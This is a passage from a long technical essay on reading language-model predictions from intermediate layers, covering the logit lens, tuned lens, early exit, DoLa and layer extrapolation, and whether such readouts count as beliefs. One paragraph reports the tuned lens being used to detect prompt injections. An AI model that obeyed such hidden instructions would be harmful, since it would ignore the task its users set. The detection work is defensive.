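# Reading a language model's output from computation it never ran

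## What a hypothetical output is

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Researchers can also work out a hypothetical output, which is the set of probabilities the model would have given if part of its computation had gone differently, for instance if it had run for fewer or more steps.

Some researchers use hypothetical outputs to study how a model forms a prediction. Others use them to get better answers, hoping that a longer computation would have corrected the mistakes of the real one. Both groups tend to describe their results as facts about the model, such as what it was leaning towards, what it would have concluded, or what it believes. The main dispute is whether these results reflect the model or the method that produced them.

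### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one version of Llama (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

A language model given the prompt "The capital of Washington State is" should continue with "Olympia", but Seattle is the more famous city. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used these cities in *DoLa* to illustrate how a model's preference can shift from layer to layer. For simplicity, we assume that each city is one token and that the model has 32 layers, like the LLaMA-7B model they studied.

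The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state, also called the residual stream at that layer. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network that processes each position on its own. If h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and F is the change that the next layer computes, then

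h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

The short formula leaves out the earlier positions, which attention also uses. The plus sign means that each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The final state is therefore the starting vector plus 32 updates, and the state after layer 30 lacks only the last two.

After the last layer come three fixed steps. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the vector into one raw score per token, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

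logits = W · norm(h(32))

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

The model predicts the next token from only the hidden state at the last position. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the model must have moved all the relevant information to that position by the final layer. To write a longer text, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

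In the observed computation, the model runs every layer once, in order, then applies normalisation, unembedding and softmax. Suppose this produces a logit of 10.4 for Seattle, the wrong city, and 10.0 for Olympia, and every other token scores too low to matter. Softmax then gives Seattle 60% and Olympia 40%. These numbers are invented, as are all the numbers for this prompt below.

### Four ways to change the computation

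The unembedding is a matrix, so a researcher can also apply it to an earlier hidden state. The table below shows what this might give for the last three layers, with a final column that extrapolates each row linearly.

| | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 (real output) | "Layer 33" (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for Seattle | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Logit for Olympia | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
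| Probability of Olympia | 5% | 15% | 40% | 71% |

The simplest change is to stop early. A researcher takes the hidden state after layer 30, skips layers 31 and 32, and goes straight to normalisation and unembedding. Engineers call this early exit and use it to save computation. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, produces the same numbers while still letting the full model run. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that anyone using the lens assumes the remaining updates in the equation are zero. For the Washington prompt, the result is a 95% probability for Seattle. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) carefully describes such a readout as an estimate of the probability the model would assign to a word "if forced to decode at layer" l. At the last layer, the readout equals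 the real output because no layers are skipped.

Replacing the last two layers with zero is odd, because they almost always do something. A researcher can instead replace them with a simpler map. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a matrix and an offset, fitted over many texts to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output. *U-Space* (2026) uses an average Jacobian, a matrix that records how much the final hidden states tend to change when the intermediate one changes slightly. At layer 30, a map of this kind might give Seattle 70%, where the logit lens gave 95% from the same vector, because in similar hidden states the leading answer usually loses probability over the last two layers. Curth and colleagues preferred the logit lens for their own work because they wanted to know how close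 a hidden state already was to a readable answer, "rather than what it would become after further processing".

Both of those methods stay within the model's 32 layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the logits at a "virtual" layer beyond them, by fitting a straight line through each token's logits at several late layers and extending it. In the table, Olympia's logit rises by 1.5 per layer and Seattle's by only 0.2, so Olympia leads with 71% at "layer 33", which in this case corrects the model's answer. Because the line is fitted only to logits, the virtual layer has no hidden state that a further layer could take as input.

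The remaining option is to run the model for longer and observe its output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, sent hidden states through some of the middle layers again in models that weren't trained for it. Plain repetition usually made the answers worse, because the layers after the repeated block had learned to work with the state that a single pass produces. Looped models suit the experiment better, since they apply the same block of layers several times by design, and *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the number of loops can change after training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), for example, reports runs of up to eight passes in models trained with at most four. The table doesn't help predict what extra passes would do to the Washington prompt, so somebody has to run them,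 and the answer could be Olympia, Seattle or nonsense.

Hypothetical outputs can also vary along axes other than depth. For example, a researcher can estimate tokens the model has not yet written, or what it would output after further training. He et al. mention related work that extrapolates from models of different sizes to a much larger one that nobody has built.

### The missing layer

The extrapolated output differs from the other kinds because it depends on a layer that doesn't exist. In an ordinary 32-layer model, layers 31 and 32 have weights, so anyone with the model can compute exactly what it outputs without them. The model has no layer 33, so what that layer would output is undefined until someone specifies it.

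There are many ways to add a 33rd layer. They give different outputs, and nothing in the original model determines which one is its real next layer. If the new layer's update is zero, the output stays at 60% Seattle. The straight line gives 71% Olympia. If the new layer is a copy of layer 32, the result depends on how those weights handle an input they have never received. An engineer could also freeze the existing model and train one more layer on top, and the output would then depend on the training data. Or the engineer could train a 33-layer model from scratch. That would change all the earlier layers too, and the state after layer 32 would no longer need to be ready for the unembedding, because another layer would follow.

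The virtual layers of He and colleagues can be fractional. For one model and one set of questions, they chose layer 32.5. No transformer has half a layer, so the number is best understood as a setting that controls how far the method pushes the scores in the direction they were already moving. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), which extrapolates token probabilities from the last three layers, acknowledges that it is very hard to get a more mature representation without adding layers. A rule for adjusting scores can still be useful if it leads to more correct answers. But the calculation for the Washington prompt shows only that a line through the last three scores puts Olympia ahead, not that the model would have answered Olympia with one more layer.

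Looped models do not have this difficulty. Every pass uses the same weights, so a fifth pass is well defined even in a model that never made more than four passes in training. Only an experiment can show whether the fifth pass continues the work of the fourth.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who report a hypothetical output may be claiming that the hidden state carries certain information, that the model would output X if someone changed its computation in a stated way, or that the model believes or values X. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

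A decoder that recovers information about Olympia from a hidden state is enough to show that the state carries that information, provided the decoder isn't so powerful that it produces the right answers by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual test, which is to train the same kind of decoder on random labels. If it does almost as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the hidden state. A hidden state can also contain information that no later layer uses. Lincroft and colleagues therefore warn that the logit lens shows what is present at a layer, "not what the model will say". The philosopher Harding, whose work is discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), sets a stricter standard, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if, among other conditions, the system uses the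 information to perform its task.

To support a claim about what the model would output, a researcher must state the change to the computation and either run the changed computation or have good evidence that an estimate matches such a run. This takes almost no work for early exit, since the readout is the output of the shortened model. Showing that the model's own later layers respond to a piece of information takes more work. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the standard technique, activation patching, with two prompts. One mentions the Eiffel Tower and leads to "Paris"; the other mentions the Colosseum and leads to "Rome". The researcher copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The second prompt now leads to "Paris", which the model's own later layers have computed from the copied state.

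A single readout cannot establish a belief, because a belief should show up across many situations. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a belief-like representation be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used when the model chooses its output. In their earlier work, decoders that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true scored above 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once the sentences included negations. The decoders had found something that correlated with truth only in the first set of sentences. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that people can learn facts from a model's internal states even if those states are not knowledge.

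In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) made 16 different requests to each model about the same case, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They asked for a probability in some requests and for a decision or a bet in others. They then inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. A readout from one layer on one prompt doesn't provide this broader evidence, which comes from real outputs to many prompts. A claim about values needs at least as much evidence, since a value should guide choices in many different circumstances.

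Researchers do conflate these claims in practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls a logit-lens readout "the current belief of the model at that specific step". By that standard, the model in the Washington example believes at layer 30, with 95% confidence, that Seattle is the capital. The calculation shows only that the model would output Seattle if it stopped there. Chuang and colleagues suggest that Seattle scores high in every layer because it is a grammatically plausible way to continue the sentence.

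Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about families and had them complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". On stories with a chain of ten relationships, readouts from the intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning were right up to 50% of the time, while the model's real output was right only 10% of the time and was often just an underscore. So the hidden states carried useful information about the answer, and a model shortened to end at one of those layers would have been right more often. Curth and colleagues think the drop in accuracy may be partly due to the prompts, which lacked the format used in the model's later training. That would help explain the underscores, but it leaves open whether the model knew the answer and failed to give it.

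Work on these methods has produced four views of what hypothetical outputs mean. The first is that intermediate readouts are the model's unfinished predictions. The second is that the trend across layers can be extended past the last layer. The third is that a readout shows what the model is disposed to say, and the fourth is that the readout is a product of the instrument used to obtain it. Four questions test these views: whether the trend would continue, what happens when a model actually runs for longer, when a hypothetical output counts as a belief, and when it counts as a value.

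## The view that intermediate readouts are the model's unfinished predictions

On this view, a language model has a prediction of the next token at every layer. Each layer revises the prediction it receives, and a lens makes the current version readable. Researchers call this iterative inference. For the Washington prompt, it means Seattle really was the model's answer at layer 30, and the last two layers were partway through correcting it.

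*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes the strongest form of this view, in which each layer's input is a guess at the final output and the layer's role is to reduce the error between that guess and the true next token. An early readout would then be as much the model's own prediction as its final output is, but with fewer corrections.

### Why layers might refine a prediction

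The theoretical argument comes from image recognition. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied residual networks, which, like transformers, add each block's update to a running hidden state. They asked what kind of update the blocks would tend to learn in training.

Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Let L(h) be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a hidden state h. If a block adds a small update F, then

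L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · g

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The product F · g is negative when the update points downhill, towards a lower loss. Repeating this step for every remaining block shows that the final loss is roughly the loss at the current block plus the sum of all these products. Training lowers the final loss, so it favours updates that point downhill.

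L(h) is also the loss of a logit-lens readout, since both come from applying the last step of the network to an unfinished state. The argument therefore predicts that readouts tend to improve with depth. It doesn't guarantee this for any particular layer, because training only lowers the total. One layer can make the readout worse if a later layer more than makes up for it, and the approximation becomes inaccurate when updates are large.

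Jastrzębski and colleagues checked the prediction on networks that classify small photographs. They measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient, which is -1 if the update points straight downhill and 0 if the two are unrelated. The cosine was negative for every block, and more negative for the upper ones. In some of the networks, the lower blocks changed the hidden state drastically, and removing the first few ruined accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks tend to build new representations, while upper blocks refine a prediction that already exists. The refinements mostly affected borderline images, where a small change in probability was enough to flip the answer.

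They also ran the last block of one network for 20 extra steps. This made the values in the hidden state explode, so they scaled down the block's output. With that fix, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but the loss over the whole test set got worse.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Chance would produce much smaller values, since random vectors in a space with over eight million dimensions rarely reach even 0.001. But a cosine of at most 0.05 also means that no more than about a twentieth of an update's length lies along the downhill direction. The rest could serve another purpose, such as preparing information for later layers.

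In a second experiment, they deleted the layers of the same model one at a time, and only the loss of the first layer did serious damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes how iterative inference could explain this. If many components can make the same correction, a later one will make it when an earlier one is missing.

### The logit lens

Three years after the work on image classifiers, nostalgebraist found something similar in GPT-2 by looking at the readouts. The post *interpreting GPT* shows the top token at successive layers as the 48-layer model processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to "oregressive", the correct ending of "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was "million" and then a comma, while the real text had "billion".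 By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually already among the top candidates. The post describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step.

Because each layer only adds an update, the model's real logits can be written in terms of the state after any layer l:

logits = W · norm(h(l) + all later updates)

Setting the later updates to zero leaves the logit lens:

logit lens at layer l = W · norm(h(l))

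The formula doesn't guarantee that the results will make sense. nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate the hidden state at every layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would turn the rotated states into nonsense. GPT-2 seems not to do this for two reasons. A residual layer can easily leave the vector as it is, so the format tends to stay the same unless there is a reason to change it. GPT-2's training probably also penalised large weights, as is usual for transformers, which encourages a model to spread its work over many small steps. The lens thus depends on a tendency that models acquire in training, and a model without it could predict text equally well.

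Even in GPT-2, some predictions didn't develop gradually. nostalgebraist gave the model a text about the two meanings of "plasma" that ended "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. The model must have carried the information in a form that the lens didn't show as a likely next word. Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token. nostalgebraist also writes that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

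### Where the logit lens fails

The lens soon gave worse results on other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, and tried keeping the last transformer layer in the readout instead of skipping it. This helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues applied the extended version to GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta.

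In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the readout's top token was often the one the model had just read, not a plausible next one. If these readouts were unfinished predictions, the model would be expecting every word to occur twice in a row. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same repetition in the early layers of Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They attributed it to Mamba's use of a single matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into output scores. With a shared matrix, a state that has barely changed since the input decodes as the input. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and its early readouts almost never looked like the input.

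A readout can also look sensible but be systematically wrong. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over many texts, and compared it with the model's average at the last layer. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match, even if individual readouts were off. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits, which corresponds to the lens giving typical tokens roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

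A bias this large is a problem for the idea of a running prediction. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction, because others could then profit by betting against the agent. The bias also makes it harder to tell which word was ahead at a given layer, since the lens scores some words higher regardless of the text.

Barez and colleagues trace such failures to the assumption that an intermediate state is already in the format that the output layer takes as input. If it isn't, the model might still have a prediction at that layer, in another format, even when the readout is bad. The tuned lens is an attempt to find such predictions.

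### Building the tuned lens

The first change is to add a constant. The logit lens replaces all later updates with zero, but the average update over many texts may be far from zero. If the last layers always shift the hidden state in roughly the same direction, the lens should include that shift. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned vector b to the hidden state at each layer:

debiased lens = W · norm(h(l) + b)

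The vector is the same for every text, so apart from the effect of normalisation, it changes the score of Olympia by the same amount in a recipe as in a question about capitals. It can correct a general preference for some words but not a difference in format.

That difference is called representational drift. The same information can correspond to different directions in the hidden state at different layers. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia 12B by comparing layers' covariance matrices, which record how the numbers in the hidden state vary together across texts. Two dimensions with extremely high variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. The pattern often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the unembedding is designed to read.

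The second change is therefore a learned matrix A for each layer, which converts that layer's format into the final one:

tuned lens = W · norm(A · h(l) + b)

Belrose and colleagues call the matrix and vector together a translator. They leave the unembedding W unchanged. They also tried training a new unembedding for each layer, but this took longer and often gave worse predictions.

The last step is to train A and b. The translator starts as the logit lens, with A leaving the vector unchanged. Training then adjusts the translator to reduce the KL divergence between the readout and the model's final output, while the model stays frozen. On the Washington prompt, the model's final output gives Seattle 60% and Olympia 40%. A logit-lens readout of 95% and 5% is 0.80 bits away from this, and a tuned-lens readout of 70% and 30% is only 0.03 bits away. Training repeats this comparison over about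 65 million tokens of text. A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The translator is trained to match the model's own output, not the next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the translator for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. But it also makes the tuned lens's readout at layer 30 a forecast of the full model's output, rather than the output of a model that stops there. If some feature of the state at that layer reliably causes the last two layers to switch from Seattle to Olympia, a good translator will learn to predict the switch, and the readout will favour Olympia before the model has made the correction.

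### How well it works

Researchers usually score such predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia. Its perplexity and bias were both much lower than the logit lens's. Perplexity fell from one layer to the next, as the iterative view predicts. Paulo and colleagues found the same steady fall in Mamba and RWKV, which aren't transformers. In both, as in transformers, each layer normalises its input and adds its output to a running state.

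A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss was smaller between layers with more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation -0.78). This supports the drift explanation, because a translator should fail where the format has changed.

Translators trained on one model also worked on a further-trained version of it. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On general web text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations between people and an assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The chat training apparently left the format of the hidden states mostly intact.

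If predictions develop over the layers, harder questions should take more layers to settle. Belrose and colleagues tested this with Pythia 12B on 11 multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they used the tuned lens to find the layer after which the top answer stopped changing, and they measured difficulty by how late in training the model had settled on its answer. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of the tasks, and a negative one on two of those eight. The layer at which a readout settles therefore reflects how hard the question is for the model, at least with the tuned lens.

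Another of their applications is less informative about the iterative view. They used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its task. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that used the middle layer's hidden state, without turning it into word predictions, did about as well overall.

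### Testing whether the lens and the model use the same features

A lens could predict the output well by relying on something in the hidden state that correlates with the right answer but that the model ignores. Barez and colleagues raise this objection to the logit lens, calling it correlational, not causal. Belrose and colleagues tried to rule this out for the tuned lens by changing hidden states and observing the effects on both the readout and the real output.

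Their first test, causal basis extraction, begins by finding the features that most influence the lens's readout. They assume each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. To erase a feature, they set the state's position along that direction to its average over many texts, because setting it to zero could produce a state unlike any the model normally produces. A feature's influence is the average KL divergence between the readouts before and after the erasure. A search program finds the most influential direction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

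They then erased the same directions from the model's hidden states and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the features that most affected the lens's output also most affected the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No feature had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the features that least affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

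Two systems can depend on the same feature and still use it differently, so the second test checks whether an intervention changes the readout and the model's output in the same direction. If it doubles the probability of "dog" in the readout, it should also raise that probability in the output. Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that lies along a layer's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen text, one token at a time. They call the change in the readout the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response.

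The comparison used logarithms of probabilities, so that a doubling counts the same whether a word starts at 1% or 10%, and gave less weight to rare words. The resulting cosine, called stimulus-response alignment, is 1 when both distributions shift in the same way. In Pythia 160M, it was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

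These results are good evidence that the tuned lens uses information that the later layers also use, but weaker evidence that this information is already a prediction. Suppose one of the features represents the fact that the text is about state capitals. Erasing it would disturb both the readout and the final output, even if no layer had yet favoured a particular city. The tests don't show how much the translator contributes to turning such a feature into a word.

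### Where in the model refinement happens

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens in English, such as "the", compared with 33% at the last layer. About 80% of those early guesses differed from the model's final output. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine", in which early layers guess common words because those are the safest choice with little information about the context, and later layers replace them with words that fit.

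The logit lens, by contrast, ranks rare tokens highest for the same early states. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers. To check that the common words didn't come from a bias in training the tuned lens, they trained a new lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. But a lens trained to match the final output would also predict common words if it could extract nothing useful from a state, so the result doesn't show whether the predictions come from the model or the lens.

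Words such as "the" and "of" became the readout's top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until nearly layer 20. For correct answers three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia 6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This order makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

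Gupta and colleagues also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They took the hidden state from a prompt that asked whether a sentence's sentiment was "positive" or "negative" and copied it into a run on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter. When they copied it at a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. By that later layer, the hidden state already determined what kind of answer the model would give.

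In GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B, the tuned lens predicted where this change would occur. Gupta and colleagues found that the first layer at which the valid options filled the top places in the readout matched the layer where the copied state took over. The prediction failed for Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed near the top of the readout although it wasn't one of the options, and an option sometimes appeared in lower case.

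Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reached a similar view of the early layers in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy. From this and other experiments, they proposed four stages. The model first combines tokens into larger units, then builds up features of the task and the things mentioned in the text. In the third stage, which starts around the middle layers, the hidden state begins to line up with the vocabulary, and the last stage sharpens the prediction. The early stages do some refining, but they refine a description of the text rather than a guess at the next word.

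This fits what Jastrzębski and colleagues saw in image classifiers, and it is evidence against the strong claim that every layer revises a prediction. The upper half of a model often contains something that deserves to be called an unfinished prediction, because the remaining layers act on it. In the first few layers, a readout may be only the lens's best forecast from a state that contains no prediction yet.

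### When the early readout is the real output

Early-exit systems avoid this difficulty because they actually stop computing at an intermediate layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called CALM to make text generation faster. After each layer, CALM turns the hidden state into probabilities and computes a confidence score, for example the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the score passes a threshold, the system outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a similar rule for classification, in which the system considers only the permitted labels and returns the first one that is probable enough.

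CALM's early predictions are good partly because Schuster and colleagues trained every layer to produce a state that the output step can read. They averaged the losses of all the layers, giving more weight to the higher ones. Of the eight layers in the part of their model that writes the text, the last counted for 22% of the total and the first for 3%. An ordinary model is trained only on its final output, so whether its intermediate states are readable is largely a matter of luck.

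Stopping early also affects later tokens. Attention at layer 6 needs the layer-6 states of earlier tokens, and a token that stopped at layer 3 doesn't have one. CALM copies its layer-3 state to the layers above instead. To test whether this hurts the output, Schuster and colleagues used an idealised version of the system that always stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's. It used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 for quality, compared with 38.32 for the full model's.

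A logit-lens readout matches early exit exactly for a single token, but the two can diverge over a longer text. With the lens, the full model keeps running, and each new token follows from complete hidden states. With early exit, the shortened computation determines the tokens, and everything after them depends on copied states. CALM allows some divergence. The user sets a limit on how far the text may differ on average from what the full model would have written, and the system selects a threshold that meets the limit with 95% confidence. In the CALM paper's example, the full model would have written "the concert was wonderful and long", but the faster version's actual output is "long and wonderful".

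*Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* (Schuster, 2022) reports that CALM ran up to about three times as fast as the full model when summarising, translating and answering questions. It also reports saving almost half the computing time with no loss of quality.

Models without such training offer much less room for stopping early. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested several of them with an exit rule that could compare each layer's logits with the final ones in advance, which is an unrealistic advantage. They looked for the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing no more than about 5% in accuracy.

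| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with CALM's, because the rule here required the whole set of logits to be similar, not just the top token. Most of the newer models in the table could skip almost nothing. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is an exception because its logits are already close to their final values at early layers. Wei and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-4B and found that the one trained to follow instructions reached its final logits later than the original. In models whose logits settle late, a lens readout taken before the last few layers is usually a poor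 substitute for the final output.

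## The view that the trend can be carried past the last layer

If the model is still refining its prediction at the last layer, the final output may be unfinished. In the Washington example, Olympia is still behind Seattle at that point, but the gap is closing. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, by Das, Jin and colleagues, argues that other methods wrongly treat the last layer as fully mature. If it isn't, continuing the trend should give a better answer than the model's own.

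For the argument to hold, a correct token's score must rise faster than the scores of competing tokens, and must keep doing so past the last layer, where no one can observe it. The observation that correct tokens gain score with depth isn't enough, because softmax compares tokens with one another.

### Subtracting an early layer

Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", to bring out facts rather than to extrapolate. They reasoned that early layers supply grammar and familiar associations while later layers add facts, so subtracting an early readout from the final one should leave mostly the facts.

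Chuang and colleagues found some support for this in LLaMA-7B. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its readouts for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. In a larger set of sentences with labelled names, they looked for the layer whose readout differed most from the final one. It was layer 0, the vector the model starts with, for 76% of ordinary tokens, but layer 20 or higher for nearly 60% of tokens in names, so the model was still revising names in its late layers.

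For each new token, DoLa applies the logit lens to every second layer in a chosen range. It picks the layer a whose distribution differs most from that of the last layer L, and gives each token the score

DoLa score = log probability at L − log probability at a

On the Washington prompt, contrasting layer 32 with layer 30 gives Seattle a score of 10.4 − 10.0 = 0.4 and Olympia a score of 10.0 − 7.0 = 3.0. (Logits can replace log probabilities here because, within each layer, the two differ by the same amount for every token.) After softmax, Olympia has a probability of 93%.

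Subtraction alone would also favor implausible tokens. A token that climbed from −5 to 4 would gain 9 and beat both cities, even though its final probability is very low. DoLa therefore uses a plausibility filter from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracts a small model's scores from a large model's. The filter discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, which means every token more than 2.3 logits behind, and Olympia is well within that limit.

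DoLa improved all four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. LLaMA-7B's score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. LLaMA-33B normally gives July 4, 1776 as the official signing date of the Declaration of Independence, but with DoLa it gives the correct date, August 2. LLaMA-7B also improved from 60.1% to 64.1% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, but fell from 10.8% to 10.5% on school mathematics. DoLa lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at picking the true continuation of a news passage from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models have learned too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way.

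### The contrast as a straight line

Sharma, O'Brien and McAuley (2024), in *Linear Layer Extrapolation for Fine-Grained Emotion Classification*, showed that subtracting an early layer amounts to drawing a line through two points. The line passes through a token's score at layer a and its score at layer L. At a later layer t it reaches

score(t) = score(L) + (t − L) · (score(L) − score(a)) / (L − a)

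Let b stand for (t − L) / (L − a), the distance extrapolated as a fraction of the distance observed. The formula becomes

score(t) = (1 + b) · score(L) − b · score(a)

and solving the definition of b for t gives the layer that the line has reached:

t = (1 + b) · L − b · a

If a = 24, L = 32 and b = 0.5, then t is layer 36. A token that scores 2 at layer 24 and 5 at layer 32 gains 3 points in eight layers, so at the same rate it would reach 6.5 at layer 36. A token that goes from 5 to 5.5 over the same layers would reach only 5.75. The first token is 0.5 points behind at layer 32, the last real layer, but 0.75 points ahead at layer 36.

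DoLa subtracts the early layer at full weight, which corresponds to an infinite b. As b grows, the score at L matters less relative to the rise from a to L, and in the limit only the rise counts. In these terms, DoLa ranks tokens by where they would stand infinitely many layers later, and only the filter keeps its answer close to the model's real output.

Sharma and colleagues used a finite b, but noticed that a constant value makes the target layer vary with the early layer. With b = 0.5, the target is layer 40 when the early layer is 16, and layer 33 when the early layer is 30. They therefore fixed the target layer, t, and calculated b for each case. They tested this on four models they had trained to label the emotion in a short text. The average F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of cases found, rose by 1.9 to 3.7 points.

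On one dataset, 69% to 79% of the corrections, depending on the model, changed the label from "neutral" to a specific emotion. Values of b above 1, which extrapolate further than the stretch of layers observed, generally made the results worse. On a dataset where the scores hardly changed between layers, the method made little difference.

### Extrapolating only the steady movers

Das and colleagues extrapolate first and contrast afterwards. They describe the trigger for extrapolation as a drastic change in entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, at the last layer. Their algorithm measures this indirectly by comparing the distance between the last two readouts with the distance one layer earlier. It extrapolates if the two distances differ by more than a set proportion.

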